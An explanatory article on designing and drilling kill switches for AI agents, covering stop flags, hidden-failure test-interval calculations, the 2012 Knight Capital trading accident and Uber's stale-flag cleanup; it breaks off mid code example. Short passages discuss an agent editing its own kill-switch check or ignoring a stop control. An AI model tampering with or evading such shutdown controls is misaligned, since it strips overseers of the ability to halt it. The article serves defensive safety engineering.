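# Testing AI agent kill switches: shutdown drills and the decay of unused stop flags

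## Kill switches, feature flags and failures that stay hidden until use

An AI agent kill switch is a control that lets an authorised person or an automatic rule immediately stop a running agent or remove one of its capabilities. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. It may answer emails, issue refunds, change code or run commands on a server. The kill switch is often a setting that the agent's software checks while it runs. People seldom use that setting, but engineers keep changing the software around it, and any of those changes can break the switch without a visible sign. Engineers who maintain standby equipment in factories and power plants have long dealt with this problem by running the equipment at intervals to check that it works. A shutdown drill applies the same test to an agent's kill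 switch.

### What an agent is, and what stops it

Definitions of an agent differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, applied four tests instead of proposing another definition. A product had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It had to break a high-level goal into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It also needed write access to a computer and the ability to handle loosely worded instructions across different tasks. Write access makes a kill switch urgent because an agent may delete files before anyone looks at the screen, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only when somebody follows it.

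Staufer and colleagues also looked for stop controls and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented stop option for four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), all of which run autonomously. On some business platforms, the operator can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The counts are as of the end of 2025 and are based on public documentation. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents, so the 20 may include some whose stop controls don't work.

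Kill switches come in several strengths. Stephen Bigelow, writing for TechTarget, lists a manual dashboard button, a hard stop that cuts network connections and revokes the agent's keys, a quarantine that suspends one session, and a circuit breaker that trips automatically, for example when spending passes a limit. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), by an international group of researchers, calls for switches that can stop a single task, a session or the whole system, and requires them to sit outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

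The simplest version uses a feature flag: a setting, read by running software, that turns a piece of behaviour on or off without anyone installing new code. A feature flag that a company keeps as a kill switch is a stop flag. In simplified code, an agent's software reads it like this:

```
while the task is unfinished:
    action = model.propose_next_action(task, history)

    if flags.read("agent_may_run") is not true:
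        cancel_queued_actions()
        end_session_and_exit()

    result = tools.carry_out(action)
    history.add(action, result)
```

When the model proposes an action, the ordinary program around it reads the flag and passes the action to a tool only if the flag is true. Setting `agent_may_run` to false therefore stops the agent before its next action but doesn't interrupt the current one, so a ten-minute command that has already started will run to the end. A job that the agent has already handed to another system will also continue unless the cancelling step reaches it. This work in flight makes up a large part of the time to stop, which runs from the order to stop until the last action the agent causes.

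A flag's name can determine whether an agent stops or keeps running when the flag's entry is missing. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, the software consultant Pete Hodgson (2017) gives a minimal flag reader in JavaScript that looks a name up in a table and returns whatever it finds. If the name is missing, the reader returns an empty value, which the language treats as false. If engineers had called the flag `agent_stopped`, a misspelt or deleted entry would be read as "not stopped", and the agent would go on working. Naming the flag `agent_may_run` would make the same slip halt the agent. Bigelow recommends designing for the second outcome, so that an agent that loses contact with its control drops into a locked or limited mode. However, an outage of the flag service then halts every agent in the company, and a team that cannot tolerate such outages will be tempted to reverse the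 default.

Where a flag's setting is stored affects how quickly it can be changed. Hodgson lists options ranging from values written into the code, to configuration files, to a database or a cluster of servers that automatically sends changes to every machine. Changing a flag in a configuration file usually means redeploying the software, which is tolerable for a product launch but far too slow for stopping an agent that is sending wrong payments. Bigelow notes that pushing a change to machines is faster than waiting for them to check the flag's value at intervals.

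An agent with permission to edit files on the machine where it runs may be able to edit a kill-switch check inside its own program, whatever the flag is named and wherever it is stored. That possibility is enough to justify a second barrier. Bigelow goes further and asserts, on the basis of logic rather than experiment, that an agent with the option to ignore a kill switch will ignore it. In a case study that the Singapore AI Safety Institute cites, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and technology, recommends running critical safeguards in the surrounding infrastructure, on a control plane (the layer of software that manages other software) separate from the agent. Revoking the agent's credentials works in this way, because the mailbox or the bank then refuses the agent's requests whether or not the agent cooperates.

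### Flags to delete and flags to keep

Most feature flags have nothing to do with emergencies. Hodgson sorts them by how long they should live and by how often their value needs to change:

| Type of flag | Purpose | How long it should live |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Hide unfinished work in software that is already running | A week or two; longer for some product launches |
| Experiment | Show different versions to different groups of users | Hours to weeks |
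| Permissioning | Give certain users, such as paying customers, extra features | Possibly years |
| Operational | Let operators turn off or reduce a feature in trouble | Mostly short; a few almost indefinitely |

A release flag is meant to be temporary. Once the new feature works for everybody, the flag and the old code behind it only make work for engineers, who have to read around them, and testers, who have to allow for both positions. Hodgson compares flags to inventory with a carrying cost. He describes teams that schedule a flag's removal on the day they create it, and others that set "time bombs", which make a test fail or keep the program from starting if the flag is still there after its expiry date. He warns of the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose mishandled flag contributed to a loss of $460 million in 2012.

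The flags in the last row of the table need the opposite treatment. Hodgson notes that many systems keep a small number of long-lived "Kill Switches" that operators use to shed non-vital work under heavy load. He once advised an online retailer that could turn off many minor features of its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale. Launches recur, so such a switch is used occasionally. An agent's stop flag is meant for an event that its owners hope will never happen, so it can stay in the same position for years.

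arc42's *Feature Toggles*, a short guide for software architects, gives operational flags a shorter life than Hodgson does. It puts their lifespan at "hours to days" and uses a kill switch for a misbehaving service as its example. The two accounts are compatible if the guide means a switch that engineers add for one risky rollout and remove when the risk has passed. But a team that applied the shorter lifespan to every kill switch would delete its permanent ones. A permanent switch looks the same as a temporary one that was never removed, since both are old flags that nobody has touched for a long time. Engineers can tell them apart only from a written record of each flag's purpose. Hodgson recommends recording a plain description of what the flag does, a named contact and, where appropriate, an expiry date.

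Engineers who keep a flag must also test it. Hodgson says they must test every setting that might occur in live use, because they cannot know which one it will be when they prepare a release. Customers soon do part of this testing for a release flag, because they use the new feature every day and complain when it fails, but no customer uses the "stopped" setting of a stop flag.

### Failures that nobody sees

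Maintenance engineers call this a hidden failure, meaning a fault in a standby control that shows only when somebody tests or needs the control. The trade publication Reliabilityweb gives the example of a boiler that normally runs below 180 pounds per square inch and has a safety valve, set to open above 200, that has stuck shut. The boiler runs normally, so the operators have no reason to suspect a fault until something else goes wrong and the pressure climbs past 200.

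People soon notice when a safety device acts unnecessarily. A valve that opens when it should not will empty the boiler and bring an engineer within minutes, and a stop flag that halts agents for no reason will fill the help desk's queue. People therefore repair these faults and leave the silent ones in place, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that a switch works. This is also the best argument for the fail-safe default in the code above, which turns one kind of hidden failure, the unreadable flag, into a stoppage that everybody notices. The default does not help when the program reads the flag correctly but the flag no longer controls the work.

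During a YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried to relieve the failing system with a risky, untried procedure for shedding load, which set off a cascade of further failures. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, who recount the outage in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, concluded that people should practise recovery mechanisms beforehand, to check that the mechanisms do what they need and that they know how to use them. But shutting down an AI system can disrupt critical services that rely on it, and it may be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer has the authority to do so, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out. Both problems give people reason to leave a switch untested, which can let a failure in it stay hidden.

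### How the test interval sets the risk

Engineers working under IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, have an established answer to how often physical equipment should be tested. Lundteigen and Rausand derive it step by step in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. PFD stands for probability of failure on demand, the chance that a device does not work when someone needs it.

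Suppose a standby device suffers hidden failures at a constant rate λ (lambda) per year, and that people test it every T years. Each test reveals any failure, and a repair then makes the device as good as new. At time t after a test, the probability that the device has already failed is

1 − e^(−λt)

This starts at zero and climbs until the next test, when it falls back to zero, so that a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of the curve over one interval is

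1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, the probability that the device has failed rises in almost a straight line from 0 to λT, so it averages about half its final value. As a rule of thumb, the device is therefore out of order about λT/2 of the time.

As a hypothetical example, a stop flag might have a hidden failure rate of 0.2 a year, or one failure every five years on average. With a full test each year, λT/2 is 0.1, so the switch would be dead in about one in ten emergencies that occur at random times. With monthly tests the figure falls to 0.008, or less than one in a hundred. If nobody tests the switch for five years, λT equals 1 and the λT/2 rule of thumb is no longer accurate. The exact formula gives an average probability of 0.37 that the switch is dead during those five years, and the probability reaches 0.63 by the end.

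Lundteigen and Rausand also use the same model to derive how long a device has been dead when a test finds the failure. For a single device, this is about half the interval between tests. A company that discovers a broken stop flag in its yearly drill should therefore assume that it ran agents without a working switch for about six months, though it cannot know exactly when the flag failed.

They also calculate how many tests a device will pass before it fails one. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 failures a year, a team that drills every month would on average see about 59 successful drills, nearly five years of them, before the first failure. Anyone who wants to cancel the drills could cite that record. But the low figure of 0.008 holds only if the team keeps drilling, because monthly tests help by limiting how long a broken switch can go unnoticed.

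The right test interval also depends on how often people expect to need the switch. The guideline in *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much smaller than one, so that engineers find a fault before an emergency occurs. If a company expects to stop an agent outside drills once every two years, yearly testing gives 0.5, which is not much smaller than one, while monthly testing gives about 0.04.

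The discussion so far treats the switch as a single component. Lundteigen and Rausand divide a typical industrial safety function into a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve. The function fails if any of the three fails, so when the parts are reliable, its probability of failure is roughly the sum of theirs. An agent's kill switch has a similar chain. A person or program must detect the problem, the flag service must deliver the stop signal, and the agent's program must act on it. If each link had a hidden failure rate of 0.2 a year and was tested yearly, the chain would be broken about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for a single link.

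A second switch can reduce the need for frequent testing, but it helps much less if both switches can fail from the same cause. If either of two independent switches can stop the agent and both are tested yearly, the simplified formula gives (λT)²/3, meaning both would be out of action about 0.013 of the time. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a group of three components, of which two must function, and assume that a tenth of all failures disable all three at once. These shared failures account for about 87% of the group's unavailability. Two stop flags stored in the same database and read by the same program would share far more than a tenth of their faults. If they shared half, both would be out of action about 0.05 of the time, half the figure for a single flag. A different kind of switch, such as revoking credentials at the bank or the mail provider, is more likely to fail independently.

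### Tests that reach only part of the switch

The formula so far assumes that a test reveals every hidden failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic" for many industrial applications, because a realistic test is often impracticable or even dangerous. For example, it is dangerous to over-pressurise a chemical reactor to see whether the relief valve opens. The owners of a busy agent face a milder version of this problem, since they may be willing to flip the flag on a test copy but not to kill the live agent while it is working with customers.

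HSE gives a worked example of a shut-off valve, again with figures it labels as illustrative. The valve has a total hidden failure rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant closes for a full test only once every four years, which gives an average unavailability of 0.032. Engineers can also move the valve part of the way while the plant runs. This partial test reveals a stuck valve or a jammed solenoid, which together account for 0.009 of the failure rate, but it cannot show whether the valve closes completely. Doing it every three months reduces the average unavailability to 0.015. Testing more often than that gains almost nothing. Even hourly partial tests would leave it at 0.014, because the faults they miss are found only at the full test every four years.

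For the general case, engineers use proof test coverage, the share of the hidden failure rate that a test can reveal. In the formula in *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from the control-equipment maker Yokogawa, the failures a test can reveal accumulate only over the test interval, while the rest accumulate over the whole life of the system.

Suppose the stop flag fails at a rate of 0.2 a year, monthly tests can detect 60% of those failures, and nobody runs a full test for five years. The failures that monthly tests can detect have a rate of 0.12 a year and add only 0.005 to the average. The rest have a rate of 0.08 a year and can go undetected for up to five years, so they add 0.176 by the exact formula. The total is about 0.18. The table compares this with the earlier cases, and all its figures are illustrations based on the invented rate of 0.2.

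| Testing of the stop flag | Average probability that it is dead | Probability just before the next test, or after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every month | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Full test every year | 0.09 (rule of thumb: 0.1) | 0.18 |
| Monthly test that reveals 60% of the failure rate, no full test for five years | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| No test for five years | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Sixty successful partial tests thus leave the company worse off than five full ones would. The partial tests halve the risk the company would face with no testing, but a manager who sees monthly passes will probably assume the company is in the first row of the table, not the third. Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter in the company's book on running large systems, notes that passing tests do not necessarily prove reliability, whereas failing tests generally prove its absence.

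### Where the comparison with hardware breaks

Software does not wear out. A valve corrodes even if nobody touches the plant, so it makes sense to give it a failure rate per year. Code that stopped the agent yesterday will stop it today unless something around the code has changed, so time matters only because those changes accumulate.

Walcer and colleagues describe a failure of this sort from March 2022, when Google's payments system broke down after engineers removed a single field from a database. They had already removed every use of the field from the code, but one part of the system received updates slowly and was still running an older version that needed it. Changes outside the software can also trigger such failures. In March 2020, a shift in traffic patterns triggered an undiscovered bug in a network device, causing a large regional outage at Google.

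A better model for a stop flag therefore counts changes. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that each change to the agent or its surroundings has a 1% chance of breaking the switch. After n changes without a test, the probability that the switch is broken is

1 − 0.99^n

The chance that the switch is dead is just under 10% after 10 changes and 39% after 50. If those 50 changes are spread over a year, this is equivalent to a hidden failure rate of about 0.5 a year. A team that makes them in a month has a 39% chance of a dead switch before its first monthly drill. A second team that also drills monthly but makes only four changes a month never goes above 4%. For the first team, it makes more sense to schedule drills by the number and kind of changes than by date.

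This model is also crude. It treats every change as independent and equally dangerous, although a new system for running background jobs is far more likely to disable a kill switch than a spelling correction in a menu. It also assumes that somebody can list the changes that matter, which is hard when some of them happen at a supplier. The hardware engineer's phrase "as good as new" fits badly because repairing a broken stop flag changes the code, which could break something.

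Unlike a valve, a stop flag can be tested automatically after every code change, with almost no effort. Hodgson's advice to test both positions of a flag before release amounts to this. If such a test caught every fault, the chance of a broken switch in service would stay close to zero. But an automatic test is usually only a partial test, because it runs on a copy of the system with test accounts and an empty queue. Walcer and colleagues describe a Google Calendar outage that a good deal of testing failed to prevent, because the tests had not taken the same path as real use. If an automatic test catches 60% of the breakages in the example, each change still has a 0.4% chance of breaking the switch undetected, and after 50 changes the probability that the switch is broken is about 18%.

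## Knight Capital, 2012: a reused flag that started old code

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a software update restarted code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The old flag that set off the accident activated a trading function and was not a kill switch. The case is therefore direct evidence about dormant code and about people improvising a stop under pressure, but it bears on untested stop flags only by analogy.

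The most detailed public record of the accident is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. John Allspaw, a web-operations engineer, argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that engineers should not treat the order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC's job was to list the rules Knight had broken, and the order leaves out most of what the staff saw and why their choices made sense to them. It is therefore good evidence for the sequence of events but much weaker evidence for why people acted as they did.

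### From 2003 to the eighth server

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a program named SMARS, which received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders for one or more trading venues. One of its older functions was Power Peg, which Henrico Dolfing (2019) describes as a test program that deliberately bought high and sold low. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an engineer's second-hand account that draws partly on unnamed insiders, describes it as a tool for human traders that renewed an order at the same price each time somebody traded against it. The SEC did not explain Power Peg's purpose, and the rest of the story doesn't depend on it.

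Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order carrying the right flag could still start it. A counter in the code added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, Knight's engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS to use it in another application. They did not retest Power Peg, so they did not discover that it would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

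*The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the 2005 change made the tests for Power Peg fail, and that engineers deleted the tests because nobody used the function any more. The SEC's findings don't include this detail. If so, automatic tests caught the fault and the engineers disregarded the result. Either way, a change elsewhere broke the counter that was meant to stop Power Peg, and it stayed broken for seven years without a visible sign. This is the case's closest parallel to a dead stop flag, although nobody was relying on the counter during those years.

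The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The engineers intended this code to replace Power Peg, a retired function, and they reused Power Peg's flag to activate it. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they did this because the compact format in which Knight's programs exchanged orders had no room for another flag. On servers with the new code, "yes" now marked an order for the exchange's program, but on servers with the old code it still started Power Peg. Reusing a flag this way is safe only if every server has the new code before anyone sends a flagged order.

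Starting July 27, Knight installed the new code over several days, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The engineer blames a home-made installation script, which skipped a server that was down for maintenance and then reported success. Knight had also successfully tried the new kind of order on a live server, but that server happened to have the new code. Those details are plausible but uncertain, since the engineer counts ten SMARS servers and the SEC counted eight.

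### Why the orders kept coming

To see the effect of the missing counter, suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one the SEC described.

| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Power Peg with a working counter | Power Peg on August 1, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Sends another | Sends another |
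| 2 | 200 | Sends another | Sends another |
| 3 | 300 | Stops: the parent order is complete | Sends another |
| 4 | 400 | | Sends another |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | | Sends another |

Another part of Knight's systems registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth bought and sold continuously.

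That morning, Power Peg processed 212 small customer orders, called parent orders, which led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. On average, each parent order produced nearly 19,000 trades covering almost 1.9 million shares, and Knight traded about 1,500 times a second. The SEC (2013) reported 4 million orders in its press release, but in its formal findings it counted 4 million executions and said only that there were "millions" of orders.

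By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reports that the exchange reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, those where prices had moved at least 30% from the start of trading. Knight had to close the remaining positions at a loss.

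Press accounts often put that loss at $440 million, as in Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). The figure comes from Knight Capital (2012), which announced it as an approximate pre-tax loss the day after the accident. In its third-quarter results, the company raised its figure for the trading losses to $457.6 million and added $3.5 million in professional fees, for a total of $461.1 million. The SEC's "over $460 million" matches the total with fees.

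Knight told investors in August there was substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business, according to the filing reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). It survived by raising $400 million from a group of investors, who could convert their stake into most of the company. Knight merged with the trading firm Getco the following year.

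### Forty-five minutes of trading

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's internal systems began sending automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A different set of orders, meant for trading before the opening, had triggered them. The system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff by 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the recipients did not usually read them.

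The SEC concluded that monitoring these e-mails could have prevented the event. Allspaw asks on Kitchen Soap whether Knight's systems had sent such messages before and whether the recipients had any reason to trust them. The SEC's findings contain no answer. If staff often got these e-mails on ordinary days, they had good reason to ignore them. The wording cannot have helped, because "Power Peg disabled" looks like a routine note about a function Knight had retired long ago.

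Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that Duncan Niederauer, the stock exchange's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Knight's senior staff also soon saw a large position building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so the staff could not tell at once where the new trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits for each account, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

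Knight had several limits, but none of them stopped SMARS. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order, and the firm's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that size. A price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened, for the opening auction. One of Knight's trading groups had controls that automatically shut down some of its strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS had no equivalent. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

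The technology team therefore tried to find the cause while the router went on trading. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This put Power Peg back on those servers, and orders still arriving with the flag set to "yes" now started the old function there as well.

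Allspaw defends the decision to roll back, since returning to the last working version is a normal response to trouble after an update. But the old version had worked only while nobody sent it orders with the reused flag, so the team would also have had to stop the flagged orders before they reached the router. Even that might not have halted the parent orders already in Power Peg, because the code had no working way to finish them. Cutting the router's connection to the exchanges would have been a surer way to stop them.

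How the trading ended is unclear. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, somebody flipped "the kill switch" at 10:15 and halted all the firm's trading for the day. But Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that week that Knight employees and rival traders were still asking where the off switch had been. Markets Media quoted Jamil Nazarali, an executive at the trading firm Citadel, as saying that a kill switch "either was lacking or failed". The SEC did not describe how the trading was stopped. Total trading on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times its recent average, and was almost back to normal by 10:15, so Knight's orders may have slowed before anyone used a kill switch.

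The 45 minutes usually cited is therefore how long the malfunction lasted, and it remains unknown how long the system took to stop after the order was given. If the engineer's account is right, Knight had a working switch, but the staff spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault and attempting repairs before they used it. If Nazarali was right, Knight had no switch to use. A drill that consists of pressing the switch when nothing is wrong will expose a broken or missing switch, but it won't show whether the people on duty know when to press it.

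Knight also had a duty that weighed against stopping. It was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell for others, and such firms must stay open unless there is a major error, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). Other high-speed traders can leave the market the moment something looks wrong. No account shows that this duty kept anyone from stopping on August 1, though it would give a cautious manager a reason to look for a repair before halting trading. Allspaw (2019) later contrasted Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading in 2015, when discussing "sacrifice decisions", where people give up one goal to protect a more important one.

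After the accident, exchanges and regulators took up the idea of a kill switch outside the firm. The idea dominated an SEC meeting that autumn, and nearly all the participants supported it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). The four largest US stock exchanges said they were ready to install switches that would trip when a member's trading passed a set limit. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, objected that one might shut down all of a firm's trading when only one part was at fault. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* points out that such a switch might also have saved his firm a great deal of money.

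Joyce's worry is fair, but it supports a narrower switch. The SMARS router handled about 1% of US share trading and Knight as a whole about 10%, so a switch that stopped only SMARS would have left most of the business running. Shutting down only the router would also have been easier to order in the first few minutes, when nobody yet knew how bad the losses were.

### A recovery test that cost $7.5 million

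Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because of a drill. It used test data to rehearse disaster recovery over a weekend in October 2011, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data afterward. On Monday morning, the desk's software automatically quoted prices to the market based on that data.

The damage occurred when Knight returned to normal work without confirming that the live system had stopped using the practice data. The SEC did not criticise Knight for running the test itself. A shutdown drill on an AI agent carries the same risk, since people may create test accounts, redirect messages or change settings and forget to reverse one of them. Somebody has to check the restored system before it goes back to real work, and that work should be counted as part of the drill. This one incident shows that drills can do harm, but not how often they do.

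Knight afterwards added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and limited the system to market hours. It also changed the pricing software to stop offering prices as soon as it received a trade. Knight added this automatic stop only to the system that had just failed. The SEC criticised the response as too narrow because the firm did not ask whether its other programs, such as SMARS, could also send erroneous orders.

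Allspaw warns against reading such episodes as missed signs of a later accident, because they stand out only to people who know the accident happened. This is a fair defence of the individuals involved. It is a less persuasive defence of the firm, which knew from a recent $7.5 million loss that one of its trading programs could run on bad data without anyone stopping it.

### Which failure to blame

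In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its systems. The case was the SEC's first under its market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls on their trading and keep reviewing them. The SEC faulted Knight for leaving unused code on live servers, not retesting it in 2005, deploying new code without a check, and having no automatic limits or incident plan. It said a simple double-check of the deployment could have averted the accident.

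J. R. Varma, who blogs about finance, ranks the failures differently in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013). He thinks the missing retest in 2005 was the worst and the missed server perhaps the least serious. The market access rule dates only from 2010. Varma suspects that the SEC found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million over a technician's failure to copy a file, so it padded its case with other complaints.

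Removing any one of the early conditions would probably have prevented the accident. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flagged orders could not have started it on the eighth server. Cleaning up old flags, which Uber later automated, removes this kind of unused code. If the engineers had retested Power Peg in 2005 and repaired the counter, it would have stopped after filling each order. A new flag would not have triggered the old code, and a second technician might have spotted the missed server. All this is easy to see afterwards, and it is no reason to single out the person who copied the files.

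These remedies differ in how much else they would prevent. Deleting Power Peg would have removed one dangerous function. Checking deployments guards against missed servers in every future update, but it depends on a person's attention. An automatic limit on what the router could send would have cut the loss whatever the cause, including causes nobody at Knight had imagined, though it would not have prevented the fault, and some erroneous trades would have gone through before it tripped. The limit is therefore the most valuable of these remedies for a company that cannot list every way its software might go wrong.

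Varma disputes this part of the SEC's case. He argues that code that receives instructions only from other code does not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program does not ask for a customer's password at every step. The comparison fails for SMARS because the 212 orders that entered it were valid. The fault arose inside the router, so only a check on its output could have caught it. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that trading firms came to the same view and that risk checks at the last stage of order processing became universal in the industry.

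Some researchers doubt that any list of remedies can rule out such accidents. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with people in the markets and on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too fast for people to step in. He also thought extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity and overconfidence. Min and Borch nevertheless advise trading firms to copy organisations with long safety records, which look for small failures and act on them early, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. Perrow's theory fits the Knight case, in which three harmless-looking decisions, taken over nine years, combined on one server. Knight still should have had an automatic stop, because people cannot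 step in quickly enough when a fault develops that fast.

An automatic limit would have needed testing too, and Knight had reviewed its existing controls only narrowly. Before the market access rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so they did not notice that nothing was in place to stop it.

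## Uber and the removal of stale feature flags

Companies that use feature flags tend to accumulate leftover code like Knight's Power Peg, though usually with milder consequences. A flag that stays in the code after it is no longer needed is called a stale flag. Engineers consider stale flags technical debt, meaning leftovers and shortcuts that make later work on a program slower and riskier.

Uber had over 6,000 flags across its apps, according to InfoQ's *How Uber Deals with Unreachable Code Associated to Feature Flags* (2020), and its engineers built a tool named Piranha to delete the stale ones. Such tools may also propose deleting a kill switch's stop flag if nobody has needed it for years.

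### What each extra flag costs

Each on/off flag splits a program into two branches, so n independent flags allow 2^n combinations of settings. Suppose a customer-service agent has a stop flag, `agent_may_run`, and two release flags, `new_refund_form` and `bulk_refunds`, that have been on for everybody for two years. These three flags allow eight combinations, but customers use only the one with every flag on. A tester who turns off one flag at a time covers three more. The other four, which have at least two flags off, never run.

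Suppose the old code behind `bulk_refunds` sends payments to a queue that the stop routine cannot cancel. This causes no problem while the flag is on. If an engineer turns it off during an unrelated incident, the agent goes back to the old queue. Setting `agent_may_run` to false will then stop the agent, but the queued payments will still go out. The fault appears only when both flags are off, so the tester misses it by testing one flag at a time. Deleting the two stale flags would leave only two combinations, running and stopped, and one drill would cover the stopped one.

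Ten on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations and 20 allow 1,048,576, which would take 12 days to test at one second each. Testing every combination of 30 flags would take 34 years. These figures overstate the danger, because most flags don't interact. Twenty flags form only 190 pairs with four settings each, and a team can test all 760. But somebody has to know which flags interact, and that gets harder as the people who wrote them leave.

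Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020), in *Introducing Piranha*, write that stale flags slow down builds and create the extra reading and testing that Hodgson described. They also warn that an error in the flag service could make dead code run again, but describe no case of this. Uber's *PolyglotPiranha*, the project page for a later version of the tool, adds that a stale flag can interfere with other flags nested inside its branches. An agent's stop check would never run if it were inside a branch that is always off.

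### How long flags stay, and why

In an early study of Google's Chrome browser, Rahman and colleagues found that flags supported rapid releases but could add technical debt and maintenance work. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) summarises that research and a later study by Hoyos and colleagues, who examined 12 Python projects and surveyed 61 practitioners. Developers in those projects removed three-quarters of flags within 49 weeks but never removed some of the others, including flags not designed to last.

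*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) followed flags through the version histories of two large open-source systems. Developers of Kubernetes, which runs software across clusters of machines, added 603 flags in about eight and a half years and removed 448. Developers of GitLab, a platform for building software, added 3,442 in five years and removed 3,038. Half of the Kubernetes flags survived for at least 734 days, compared with 185 days in GitLab. Kubernetes releases new versions less often, and in both projects the typical flag lasted about six release cycles. A fixed rule such as "delete after six months" would therefore suit GitLab but be far too short for Kubernetes.

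Eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had lasted longer than any flag ever removed from those projects. Tërnava regards them as permanent in practice and infers that a flag past this age is much less likely to be removed. The data cannot establish that, because by definition nobody had yet removed a flag that old. Some of the flags may also be there on purpose, since Tërnava's count includes GitLab's `ops` directory, whose name suggests operational flags.

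Developers often mean to remove a flag but keep putting it off. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) quotes one as saying "it's always next week". InfoQ lists three reasons from Uber's experience: unclear records of which flags were stale, owners who had changed jobs, and little incentive to clean up. These causes matter for kill switches too, because a company that has lost track of a flag's owner cannot ask that person whether the flag is still needed.

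### How Piranha removes a flag

Piranha's weekly process searches Uber's flag management system for flags that have been rolled out to 100% of users or rolled back to zero, and that nobody has modified for a period chosen by each team, such as eight weeks. For each flag it finds, Piranha receives the flag's name, its author and the value to treat as permanent.

The tool then parses the source code into a tree of expressions and rewrites it as if the flag always had that value. Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues (2024) illustrate the steps in *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* with a flag function named `isLocEnabled`, which they fix at true. The `||` sign means "or".

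```
Original:
    if (isLocEnabled() || x > 0) { return x + 1 }
    return 2

Replace the flag with its fixed value:
    if (true || x > 0) { return x + 1 }
    return 2

"True or anything" is always true:
    if (true) { return x + 1 }
    return 2

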